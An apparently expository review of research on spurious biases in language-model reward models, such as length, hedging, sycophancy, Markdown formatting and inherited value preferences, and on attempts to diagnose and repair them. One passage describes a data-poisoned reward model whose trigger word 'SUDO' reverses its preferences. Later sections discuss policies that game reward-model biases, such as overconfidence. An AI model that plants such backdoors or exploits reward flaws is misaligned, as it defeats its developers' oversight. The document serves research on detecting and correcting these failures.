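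In multiple-choice questions, v2 also strongly favoured whichever answer came last, while the other models tended to favour the first. On maths questions, the standard deviation of v2's accuracy across the four answer positions was 27.7 points before the correction and 4.3 after. For Skywork's Llama model, it was 7.6 before and 7.7 after.

Fein and colleagues classify length, hedging and answer order as simple failures, meaning that removing one or a few directions corrects them well enough to be useful. Answer order is a borderline case, since the correction significantly helped only some of the models. Removing the directions for all three failures lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

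### Failures that resisted the correction

They classify sycophancy and a preference for the style of particular language models as complex. To measure sycophancy, they added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that the reward model otherwise got right. The models then preferred the wrong answer between 24% (Skywork's larger Qwen model) and 63% (v2) of the time.

Removing a direction for agreement reduced how often AllenAI's model followed wrong suggestions on exam questions, from 50% to 36%. But on questions that the model would otherwise have got wrong, it also reduced how often the model followed correct suggestions, from 83% to 37%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the direction overlaps with useful signals.

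The loss of helpful agreement is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a perfect correction would cause the same loss. A reward model that completely ignored users' opinions would never benefit from a correct suggestion. The stronger evidence is that harmful agreement often persisted. On maths questions, AllenAI's model followed wrong suggestions 76% of the time before the correction and 89% after.

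To measure the effect of style, Fein and colleagues calculated how probable 4,800 responses were according to each of ten language models. For a language model $m$, the measure is

$$\Delta s_m=s_m-\text{median of } s \text{ over the other nine models}$$

where $s$ is the log-probability of the response divided by its length in bytes. A high value means that the text is more typical of $m$ than of the others. All five reward models' scores correlated with this measure for some language models. The average strength was only about 0.1, but individual correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4.

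This is another naive comparison, because responses typical of a particular language model may also be more accurate or better organised. Having one language model paraphrase another's answers without changing their content would come closer to isolating style.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A direction found by subtracting the average activations of one group of responses from those of another includes everything that differed between the two groups. A response's activations are a list of numbers, which is hard to separate into properties because each number helps represent many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that re-describes the list in terms that are easier to separate.

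Its encoder converts the activations $h$ into a much longer list $f$, whose entries are called features. Nearly all of them are zero for any given token. The decoder has a fixed direction for each feature, multiplies it by the feature's value, and adds up the results to recover something close to $h$. A standard way to train both parts is to minimise

$$\|h-\mathrm{Dec}(f)\|^2+\lambda\|f\|_1$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one recognisable property of the text, such as bold type. A researcher can set that feature to zero, decode the rest, and run the rest of the reward model on the altered activations.

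### Ten features for formatting

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this technique to find features for Markdown, the markup in which double asterisks produce bold type and hash signs produce headings. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown, each paired with a copy that had the same words without the markup. The researchers computed each feature's average activation in both versions and selected the ten features that were most consistently more active in the Markdown version.

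They then set these ten features to zero in six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. The test was RM-Bench, a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers in different styles. In its easy comparisons the correct answer has the better formatting, in the hard ones the incorrect answer does, and in the normal ones the formatting is the same. Averaged over the six models, accuracy changed as follows:

| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
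|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward models | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Ten features set to zero | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |

Accuracy fell where formatting had helped and rose where it had misled the models, as one would expect if the features carry a preference for formatting. But the gap between easy and hard cases only shrank from about 42 points to 29. Most of the gap therefore remains, although Sun and colleagues write that suppression eliminates differences based on format. Other formatting features or other differences in style may account for some of it.

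Most of the candidate features were in the second to fourth of the model's 32 layers, and Sun and colleagues infer that formatting bias is in the early layers. But they searched only the first ten, because their autoencoder had been trained on the original Llama model and reconstructed the reward models' later layers poorly. Any model that processes Markdown needs features that detect asterisks. Whether asterisks raise the score depends on what the later layers do with those features, and the search didn't cover those layers.

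Sun and colleagues took the ten features they had found in Skywork's model and suppressed them in Tulu, a reward model from AllenAI. Tulu's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on hard comparisons but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on easy ones. Tulu then did better when the *incorrect* answer had the better formatting, so the intervention seems to have replaced a preference for Markdown with one against it. When they suppressed features selected for Tulu itself, the changes were much smaller.

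### Is the autoencoder necessary?

Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations, without an autoencoder. Accuracy across the benchmark fell to between 48% and 60%, and they conclude that effective correction requires sparse features.

That conclusion is too strong. Their simpler method subtracts the same vector from every response, including those without Markdown. Fein and colleagues' method subtracts only as much of a direction as each response contains, and it corrected several biases without an autoencoder. Testing that method on Markdown would have been a fairer comparison.

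*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, but on a different problem, in which misleading phrases are added to responses. It tests two versions of a small network that adds a correction to each score, one trained on an autoencoder's sparse features and the other on the raw activations. The correction restored the right choice in 92% of cases with sparse features and 75% with raw activations, so the autoencoder helped, but most of the improvement was possible without it.

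### Features that reverse a choice

The same study looked for features behind reversed choices. It started with comparisons that a reward model got right and altered them in three ways, all supposed to leave the better response better:

- **Paraphrase.** GPT-4o reworded the tokens with the most influence on the score, for up to 15 rounds, until the choice reversed.
- **Added phrases.** The better response received a warning that it might be harmful, and the worse one an assurance that it was safe.
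- **Backdoor.** The word "SUDO" appeared in the prompt of a reward model whose training data someone had deliberately poisoned, so that this word reverses its preferences.

On Anthropic's harmlessness data, paraphrasing reversed 41% of the correct choices made by Skywork's V2 Llama model, and added phrases reversed 36%. The word "SUDO" reversed 92.5% of the poisoned model's choices. Some alterations are not as harmless as the study assumes, since a reader might reasonably mark down a response that ends with a warning about its own reliability.

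The researchers trained autoencoders with 16,384 features and selected the 200 whose activation rose most in the altered text. They suppressed these and counted how many reversed choices returned to the right answer. For the poisoned model, they also suppressed 200 features picked at random:

| Features suppressed | Paraphrase | Added phrases | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 selected | 35.4% | 50.4% | 95.1% |
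| 200 random | 34.8% | 27.0% | 14.1% |

The comparison with random features makes this the most informative experiment of its kind. The selected features clearly matter for the backdoor, but they did no better than random ones for paraphrases. The paraphrasing stopped as soon as the choice reversed, so the two scores were probably close, and almost any disturbance could have reversed some choices again. Without the random features, a reader would have taken the 35% as evidence that the study had found the cause.

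The features selected for paraphrases may partly represent GPT-4o's writing style. In Skywork's Llama model, a classifier using sparse features could tell altered comparisons from original ones with 94.6% accuracy. Accuracy dropped to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o.

In the same Skywork model, suppressing the features selected for paraphrases also turned about 14% of its correct choices into errors and lowered its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 87.0% to 81.4%. The trained correction avoided most of this damage, but it is less useful as an explanation because it spreads its weights over all 16,384 features.

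### Can the labels be trusted?

Features come without names. Usually a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label. Sun and colleagues print the labels that GPT-4o-mini gave to several of their formatting features:

| Label | What the passages have in common |
|---|---|
| "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts" | double asterisks |
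| "terms related to software installation and usage instructions" | Markdown headings and code blocks |
| "references to data structures and functions used in programming" | asterisks and underscores for emphasis |

Someone who searched these labels for formatting would have missed all three features. Sun and colleagues found them because they had compared texts that differed only in markup. The labels could still be accurate, since the second feature may respond to headings mainly in software manuals. If so, suppressing it also removes some information about software. The strongest activations aren't enough to tell whether it does. Similarly, high-scoring explanations of single neurons failed when Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested them on new text. A better test would be to see whether the feature activates on headings about other subjects and on software instructions without headings.

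*SAFER* (2025) relies more heavily on a language model's judgment. Using a safety dataset, it picks the features whose activations differ most between the human-preferred response and the other one. GPT-4o then rates each feature's relevance to safety, and *SAFER* keeps only those with the top rating of 5. According to *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, *SAFER* aims to use these features to poison or clean preference data, which would change a reward model's scores only through retraining.

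The responses in such a dataset differ in many ways at once, so a feature for apologies could pass both steps, even though an apology doesn't make a response safe. The rating would also discard a feature for capital letters, even if the score depended heavily on it. The procedure is therefore reasonable for finding features that sound relevant to safety, but poor for finding spurious ones.

### Suppressing a feature or editing the text

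Suppression has one clear advantage over editing. The reward model receives the same text both times, so a typo or a lost detail can't explain the change in score.

The off-target changes happen inside the model instead. Suppressing a feature removes everything it represents, which may be more than its label indicates. The autoencoder's reconstruction is also imperfect. Sun and colleagues found that reconstructing a single early layer changed scores by about 0.65 to 1.14 on average, even without suppressing any features. And the altered activations may be ones that no text would produce, so the reward model's response to them may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

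If suppressing a feature does not change the score, the result is also hard to interpret. The reward model may not use the property, or it may represent the property in several features and the researcher suppressed only some of them.

Suppression is therefore stronger evidence than edited text for some questions but not others. It better shows which internal features a score depends on, provided that suppressing random features changes the score less. Edited text better shows what a policy could exploit, since a policy can only change the words.

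Editing responses can be combined with looking inside the reward model. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini insert phrases such as "glad to help" into the incorrect answers in 200 comparisons about maths and code. Accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing features for politeness raised it to 66.0%. The drop suggests that polite phrases affect the model's choice, and suppressing the features helps identify which ones may be responsible. But each change is only nine or ten comparisons, and the researchers don't report how suppression affects accuracy on the original answers. If accuracy rose by five points there too, the improvement would have little to do with politeness.

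## When is a preference spurious, and where does it come from?

Experiments on edited responses can show that a friendly tone raises a reward model's score. Calling this preference spurious also requires a standard for what the score should have been. Researchers have used people's votes, a judge model's choices, or the developer's intentions, and the same response can meet one standard and fail another. If the preference is spurious, it may come from the labels in the training data, what the reward model learned from them, or the language model it started as.

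### Three verdicts on flattery

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested sycophancy with 100 prompts that express an opinion, such as the view that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. They used GPT-4o and the double rewrite from *RATE* to produce a more agreeable and a less agreeable version of each answer. People preferred the agreeable version about half the time. Three judge models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) preferred it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. The four reward models preferred it slightly less often than people did.

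| Standard | How often the agreeable version should win | Verdict on the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| People's votes | about 50% | roughly right |
| Judge models | 75–85% | too little reward for agreeableness |
| A developer who wants no flattery | never | too much reward for agreeableness |

A judge model that prefers flattering responses also limits which biases a search can find. The search by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy keeps an attribute only if the judge model prefers responses without it, so with a judge like these three, it would discard flattery no matter how much flattery raised the reward.

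Which answer people prefer depends on who is voting. In one illustration, the plain answer says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, while the jargon version mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis". Most people would choose the plain answer, but a physiologist might not. The two OpenAI reward models that Sodhi and colleagues described, one that learned from ordinary users and one that learned from experts, also had different preferences.

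A clear majority preference can hide a sizeable minority who disagree. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven preference datasets in *What's in My Human Feedback?*. In one, Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's chance of winning by 48 percentage points, yet they estimate that 18% of the annotators preferred paragraphs. A reward model that always favours lists would be wrong about nearly a fifth of these annotators.

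Sometimes a developer has good reason to overrule the majority. On LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points. Movva and colleagues read the clearest cases and found that they were correct refusals of toxic requests, which often lost to responses with unsafe content. A reward model that penalises such refusals predicts the votes well, but few developers would want to train a policy on it.

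### Five features, two measures

Bharadwaj and colleagues mostly use people's votes as their standard. Besides sycophancy, they studied length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, and vagueness, which means making many general claims instead of a few specific ones. They made all the edited pairs in the same way. For each feature, let $y'_i$ be the version of response $i$ with more of the feature and $y_i$ the version with less. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most of the human voters preferred $y'_i$, and 0 otherwise. The two measures are

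$$\text{Skew}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\big[r(x_i,y'_i)>r(x_i,y_i)\big],\qquad \text{Miscalibration}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \Big|\mathbf 1\big[r(x_i,y'_i)>r(x_i,y_i)\big]-h_i\Big|$$

Skew is how often the reward model prefers more of the feature, and miscalibration is how often its preference on a pair differs from the majority vote. The table gives averages over the four reward models. The last column gives the share of decided votes in which all three voters agreed, calculated from the published agreement rates.

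| Feature | Skew, reward models | Skew, people | Miscalibration | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 12.6% | 42% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | below 44% | 16% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | over 50% | 57% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% | 32% |
| Sycophancy | slightly below people's | about 50% | 40.6% | 22% |

(The paper's text doesn't state the miscalibration for length, but its overall average of 39.4% implies the limit in the table.)

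The reward models preferred the jargon version slightly less than half of the time, so on average they were nearly neutral on jargon, while people clearly disliked it. Training a policy on such a reward model wouldn't necessarily add jargon, but it would do little to discourage it.

Low miscalibration can also be misleading. Suppose that a reward model prefers more of a feature in a share $s$ of pairs and people do so in a share $h$, but their choices are otherwise unrelated. They would disagree on a share

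$$s(1-h)+h(1-s)$$

of the pairs. For structure, with both shares at 0.895, this is 19%, not far above the observed 12.6%. The close match therefore comes mostly from the fact that people and reward models both nearly always chose the list. It provides little evidence that the reward models recognise when a list is out of place. For jargon, unrelated choices would give 49% disagreement, and the observed figure is slightly higher. So the reward models' choices contained essentially no information about which jargon people would tolerate.

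### How firm is the human standard?

For every feature except vagueness, the voters were members of the public in the United States and the United Kingdom, recruited through the research platform Prolific. Three people voted on each pair, and ties were allowed.

The three voters were unanimous on only 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs. Three people tossing coins would all agree 25% of the time, or slightly less if they sometimes declared a tie. A different panel of three might have reversed many of these decisions. No model could perfectly predict votes that are partly random, although Bharadwaj and colleagues write that an ideal model would have no miscalibration.

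Majority voting also makes a mild preference look stronger. If each voter independently had a 39% chance of preferring the longer answer, a majority of three would prefer it in about 34% of pairs, which matches the result here. People still preferred the shorter answers overall, but less strongly than the majority figure suggests.

The vagueness votes were much more consistent, but the researchers cast these votes themselves because the questions required knowledge of language technology. They had designed the edits, so they could probably tell which version was supposed to be worse. Their one printed example, about how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions, also has a confound. The specific answer is in prose, while the vague one uses labelled points such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications". If many of the vague answers had this layout, some of the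 apparent preference for vagueness was a preference for structure.

### Do the training labels favour these features?

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for a cause in 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data, which was used to train all four reward models. When only one of the two responses had a list, it was labelled as preferred 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

In the edited pairs, having more of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's votes and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. These correlations suggest that reward models turn slight patterns in the training data into strong preferences.

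This explanation works less well for the individual features. The labels favour lists most clearly, but people liked lists about as much as the reward models did. The labels also slightly favour jargon, but the reward models showed almost no preference either way. Length correlated with the training labels about as it did with the votes on edited pairs, and those votes went against longer answers. So the labels in this sample apparently didn't favour length, which would mean the reward models' preference for longer answers isn't an exaggeration of a pattern in the labels.

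The labels might still have caused the preference for length. They might favour longer responses to some kinds of prompt and shorter ones to others, and the reward models might have learned only the first pattern well. The 2,500 comparisons are also a small part of a collection of about 77,000 and may not be representative of it. But the published correlations don't show that the labels caused the preference.

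### What annotators reward, and what they never get to compare

Movva and colleagues looked for patterns in preference data without choosing the features in advance. They represented each response as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, subtracted one response's list from the other's, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A language model then named the resulting features. For a feature with value $z$, they estimated its effect with the formula

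$$P(\text{people prefer the first response})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta z+\gamma\,\ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in word count and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Including $\ell$ separates the effect of the feature from that of length. Only about four features were active for a typical pair, but together they achieved about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, so these results concern matters of taste, values and safety.

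Preferences conflict across the datasets. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset. LMArena users vote against refusals, while HH-RLHF annotators vote against responses that comply with violent or illegal requests, by 14 points. Mixing these datasets gives the reward model conflicting training signals, and the result may depend on which dataset is larger.

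A reward model can also learn a preference from labels that no annotator meant to express. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The comparisons suggest that annotators were rejecting irrelevant answers, since the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. Even if each label was reasonable, a reward model could still learn to penalise the topic everywhere. Movva and colleagues raise this risk but didn't test whether any reward model had done so. Edited pairs could test this if the prompts asked for a low-carbon holiday or a less wasteful kitchen.

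Some attributes never get a label because the two responses in a comparison don't differ in them. The researchers call the attributes that do differ a dataset's measurable preferences. Annotators for Community Alignment and another dataset, PRISM, got the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mostly in style and in whether they answer at all. For Community Alignment, one language model wrote four responses with diverse values, and these differ more in content. A reward model trained on either dataset also has to score responses that differ in other ways, and the labels don't determine those scores.

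### A benchmark with patterns of its own

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searched the RewardBench 2 data for surface patterns, without testing a reward model. A language model proposed patterns as short programs, such as one that checks for Markdown headings. Each program ran on every response, and a statistical test checked whether the pattern was associated with the preferred or the rejected responses. A pattern had to pass the test on one part of the data and again on another.

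An odds ratio measures the strength of an association, and a value of 1 means no association. In the factuality questions, Markdown headings had an odds ratio of 2.83 in favour of the preferred response. 47% of responses with headings were preferred, compared with about 24% of those without. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, and every response with one was preferred. In the questions about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed.

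Ravuru and Srivastava say that their search recovers known biases of reward models, but for length it found the opposite of the known bias. In the questions with several acceptable answers, responses much longer than the prompt were associated with rejection, and in the "focus" questions, long and heavily formatted responses tended to be rejected. A reward model that preferred length would lose points on these questions, and even if it had trained on them, they wouldn't explain that preference.

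Other patterns may not be spurious, and we can't tell whether a pattern in the answers is a shortcut without knowing what the question asked. A refusal is often the right response to a dangerous request, so we would expect refusals to be preferred. The names of the houses in *Harry Potter* had an odds ratio of 3.6, which the paper attributes to noise in the annotations, but they may have been correct answers to a question about the houses.

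The paper's experiments on text classifiers show why finding a pattern in the training data isn't enough to conclude that a model relies on it. The classifiers had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The search found ten surface patterns in the training data, and the researchers edited examples to remove each pattern without changing the right answer. Nine of the ten patterns affected the classifier built on BERT, but only six affected the one built on RoBERTa, which was trained on the same data. The pattern with the largest odds ratio (10.01) had no confirmed effect on either classifier, though the test used only 27 edited examples, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The difference between BERT and RoBERTa was the same in all three training runs.

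### What the base model brings with it

A reward model also starts as a language model, usually one trained on far more text than any preference dataset contains. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a reward model's preferences come from that language model. As in their earlier work, they had reward models score single words as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. This time they used 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing, and lists of words that psychologists had sorted by theme. They mainly compared words about agency, meaning the pursuit of one's own goals ("freedom", "success"), with words about communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends").

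Across ten leading reward models, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the models ranked words for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized. On average, the ten highest-scoring words still included more communion words than agency words for the Llama-based models (3.67 and 2.33), as they did for the Gemma-based models (5 and 0).

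These ten reward models differ in training data as well as in base model, so Christian and colleagues examined the base models themselves. Before any reward training, Llama gave relatively high probabilities to agency words, and Gemma did the same for communion words. This held for both the original pretrained versions and those tuned to follow instructions.

They also asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. When developers train a policy with a penalty for drifting, the ideal result multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities therefore acts like a reward, apart from scale and a constant. For tokens that neither model would ever write, this ratio can be huge and meaningless. The researchers reduced their influence by weighting it:

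$$\tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

Here $p$ is Gemma's probability for a token and $q$ is Llama's. For the prompt about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score of all the tokens shared by the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families.

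The most direct evidence comes from training new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same comparisons with the same settings. With the Skywork data, the gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In other runs, more data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 comparisons largely removed it. But a reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after that many. A published pair of reward models also had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

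However, a preference inherited from the base model isn't necessarily spurious. People's votes in the Skywork data presumably provide little evidence about whether freedom is greater than love, and developers are unlikely to have a view. The experiment shows that the choice of base model can determine a reward model's preference when the labels don't. It tested one-word answers about values, so it doesn't show that preferences about length or vagueness also come from the base model.

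*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* studies four reward models trained on the Skywork data, two built on Llama and two on Gemma. If the two families differed consistently in their preference for length, the base model would be a plausible cause. The paper's main results average over all four models, which hides any such difference. Comparing the families would be an easy first check. It wouldn't settle the matter, because there are only four models and they also differ in size and training method, but it would show whether a controlled experiment is worth running.

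### Bad labels or bad learning?

The labels are at fault if the annotators themselves reward the attribute against the developer's wishes. The learning is at fault if the annotators wouldn't endorse the reward model's preference. The reward model may then have picked up something that merely accompanied good responses, or kept a preference of its base model that the labels never corrected. Three experiments would help to distinguish these causes:

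| Experiment | Annotators reward the attribute | Attribute accompanied good responses | Inherited from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same annotators vote on edited pairs | they favour the attribute | they don't | they don't |
| Retrain without comparisons that differ in the attribute | preference should weaken | preference should weaken | preference should remain |
| Retrain on the same data from another base model | preference should remain | preference should mostly remain | preference should change |

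The first experiment has to use the same kind of annotators who supplied the labels. The Prolific voters in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did not label the Skywork data, so they may disagree with the reward models partly because they differ from the people who did.

For refusals, there is good evidence that the problem is in the labels. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the LMArena votes, starting from Llama 3.2 3B. It picked the right response to only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe responses, which the votes do favour. When the researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained again, accuracy rose to 46.2%.

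Reversing labels is a less decisive test than removing them, though. Reversed labels train the reward model to prefer refusals, so they could also have corrected a preference that came from Llama. If deleting the 1,000 comparisons brought accuracy back to about 25%, the votes in those comparisons would be the cause. The cause would be the base model or the remaining votes if accuracy stayed near 9%.

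The cause of the preference for length is less clear. People voting on edited pairs mostly preferred the shorter versions, which suggests a fault in the learning. The sampled labels don't seem to favour longer responses either, so the preference could plausibly come from the base model, but nobody has tested this by retraining these reward models from another base model.

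## Do repairs based on these explanations work, and do the biases reach the trained policy?

If an explanation names a real cause of a reward model's choices, training the model against that cause should change its choices. He et al. and Bharadwaj et al. both tried this and got better reward models, though ordinary preference data accounts for much of the improvement He et al. report. Neither group trained a policy with a repaired reward model. The evidence that biases reach policies comes from other experiments and two episodes at OpenAI.

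### What the edited pairs teach

Both repairs start with human-labelled comparisons. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected response to add the suspected feature and leaves the preferred response unchanged. The reward model then trains on the new pair with the usual loss.

Suppose a reward model gives the two original responses 2.0 and 0.5, for a loss of 0.20. If added jargon raises the weaker response's score to 1.8, the loss rises to 0.60, and training pushes the scores apart again. If jargon has no effect on the score, the loss stays at 0.20, and training on the edited pair adds little to training on the original.

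For each suspected bias, He and colleagues sampled 500 comparisons from the Skywork preference data and had GPT-4o rewrite one response in each to add the suspected feature. A second call to GPT-4o checked that the human-preferred response was still better and that only the rewritten one had the feature. For the six suspected biases of RM-Mistral-7B, this would make 3,000 edited pairs, of which 775 passed the checks and a length limit. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary comparisons.

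Even a few hundred pairs can have a large effect if they are consistent. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) describes an experiment that planted a bias by adding comparisons in which only the preferred response contained a list. These made up 0.7% of the training data and raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

In this recipe, the feature appears only in losing responses, so the reward model can lower its loss by penalising the feature, when the aim was usually to make the model ignore it. GPT-4o also edited every losing response and none of the winning ones, so the reward model could learn to penalise traces of that editing. Adding the feature to both responses in some pairs would reduce both problems.

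### Ordinary data did much of the work

He and colleagues tested the repaired models on two benchmarks of resistance to superficial features, RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench, and on JudgeBench, which measures general ability to judge responses. As a control, they trained each reward model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. Each cell gives the percentage score of the original model, the control and the repaired model, in that order:

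| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2, 74.8, 77.8 | 62.6, 65.1, 70.4 | 58.6, 59.4, 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2, 76.2, 78.7 | 69.0, 70.1, 74.5 | 63.5, 61.6, 62.2 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 76.9, 77.6, 78.0 | 75.8, 76.4, 76.6 | 70.7, 71.5, 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, the control achieved 60% to 70% of the repaired models' gains. FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B are older than the Skywork data, so they may simply have benefited from its better comparisons. JudgeBiasBench provides stronger evidence that the edited pairs help, since the control achieved only about a third of the gain for FsfairX and a fifth for RM-Mistral-7B.

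Two of the repaired models scored slightly lower on JudgeBench. RM-Mistral-7B fell by 1.3 points, but its control fell by 1.9, so the edited pairs probably didn't cause the drop. The Skywork model fell by 0.4.

The RewardHackBench percentages are consistent with a test set of 967 comparisons, apart from a small discrepancy in one average. If the set is that size, the repaired Skywork model got four more comparisons right than its control, which is too few to show that the repair helped. The repaired RM-Mistral-7B got 24 more right than its control, and the repaired FsfairX got 30 more. Those gains are harder to attribute to chance, though they come from a single repaired version of each model.

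The benchmark's categories give some idea of whether the named biases were the right ones. The number of correct choices by RM-Mistral-7B, calculated from the published percentages, was:

| Category | Comparisons | Original | Control | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | 226 | 107 | 157 | 168 |
| Surface | 198 | 161 | 171 | 165 |
| Style | 193 | 139 | 146 | 145 |
| Sycophancy | 210 | 163 | 152 | 165 |
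| Broken reasoning | 140 | 109 | 111 | 118 |

The repaired model gained 82 correct choices, 61 of them in the off-topic category, where ordinary data alone added 50. Of the six suspected biases, only scope broadening resembles going off topic. Most of the others, such as padding and polished wording, concern surface and style, and in the categories that seem from their names to cover these, the edited pairs did no better than ordinary data. The gain over the control in the sycophancy category fits the suspected biases better, because one of them was for restating the user's details and feelings.

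So the higher score doesn't confirm that the explainer had named the causes. A direct test would be to add each of the six features to new responses and compare the change in reward before and after the repair. He and colleagues had already built the tools for this but don't report doing it. Another useful control would be to repeat the repair with edited pairs containing a feature that RM-Mistral-7B doesn't reward. If those pairs improved the benchmark score just as much, the improvement would hardly depend on which features the explainer named.

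### Five features, measured again

Bharadwaj and colleagues did measure the features directly. They retrained their four reward models with 500 to 1,000 edited pairs per feature, then repeated their measurements of skew (how often a model prefers the version with more of the feature) and miscalibration (how often it disagrees with the majority vote). The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

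| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

After retraining, the preference for every feature weakened, and average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, hardly changed. Only the improvements in miscalibration for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero, but the intervals are probably wider than necessary because they were calculated as if the measurements before and after retraining came from separate samples, when both used the same pairs.

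Miscalibration rose slightly for structure and sycophancy. The reward models' preference for lists was already about as strong as people's, and their preference for agreeable answers was slightly weaker, so reducing both moved the models away from people's votes. A developer who wants no flattery at all would still count the drop in sycophancy as progress.

The repair reduced disagreement with people over jargon mainly by making the models reject it about as often as people do, and there is little sign that the models learned when jargon is appropriate. Their preference for the jargon version fell from 47.5% to about 22%, close to people's 20.9%. If the models' choices were otherwise unrelated to the votes, that shift alone would lower disagreement from about 49% to 34%, which is 15 of the 17 points of improvement. This result is to be expected when the jargon version loses in every training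 pair.

GPT-4o wrote the edits for both training and testing, using the same kind of instructions, so the models may have learned to recognise the kind of jargon GPT-4o writes rather than jargon in general. Testing them on another language model's edits would show how much of the improvement carries over.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also pooled edited pairs for length, jargon and vagueness. The preference for all three weakened in the same model, and its RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%. But they don't report how this affected the preferences for structure and sycophancy, so either could have grown.

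### Trading length for overconfidence

*Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment in which a repair did have an unwanted side effect. The researchers used Skywork's V2 Llama reward model to train a small policy, Llama 3.2 3B, and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens in }y}{100}$$

Four policies were trained at each of three penalty strengths, $\lambda=0$, 4 and 8. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policies also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open trivia questions correctly. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change from their levels before training, so the penalty caused both changes.

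According to the paper, a policy that can no longer earn reward through length earns it through other features that the reward model overvalues, such as a confident tone. That is plausible, since Fein and colleagues found that this reward model strongly prefers unhedged answers. But the length penalty also discourages hedging directly, because a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" adds roughly ten tokens and so lowers the reward by 0.4 or 0.8 points, depending on the setting. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which could explain the lower accuracy. The penalty is large, too. At either setting, 100 extra tokens lower the reward by more than the strongest confirmed bias that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found in a Skywork model, which was worth about 3 points. Training another policy with the length penalty but no reward model would show how much of the overconfidence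 comes from brevity.

Either way, a benchmark for reward models would not have revealed the problem. Suppose two repaired reward models both score a confident answer above a hedged one, the first by 0.1 and the second by 3.0. A test of ranking accuracy can't distinguish them, because they rank the answers identically. But if the policy writes each version half the time before training, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty on drift from that policy, the ideal trained policy writes the confident version with probability $\sigma(\text{gap}/\beta)$. With $\beta=1$, that is 52% for the first reward model and 95% for the second.

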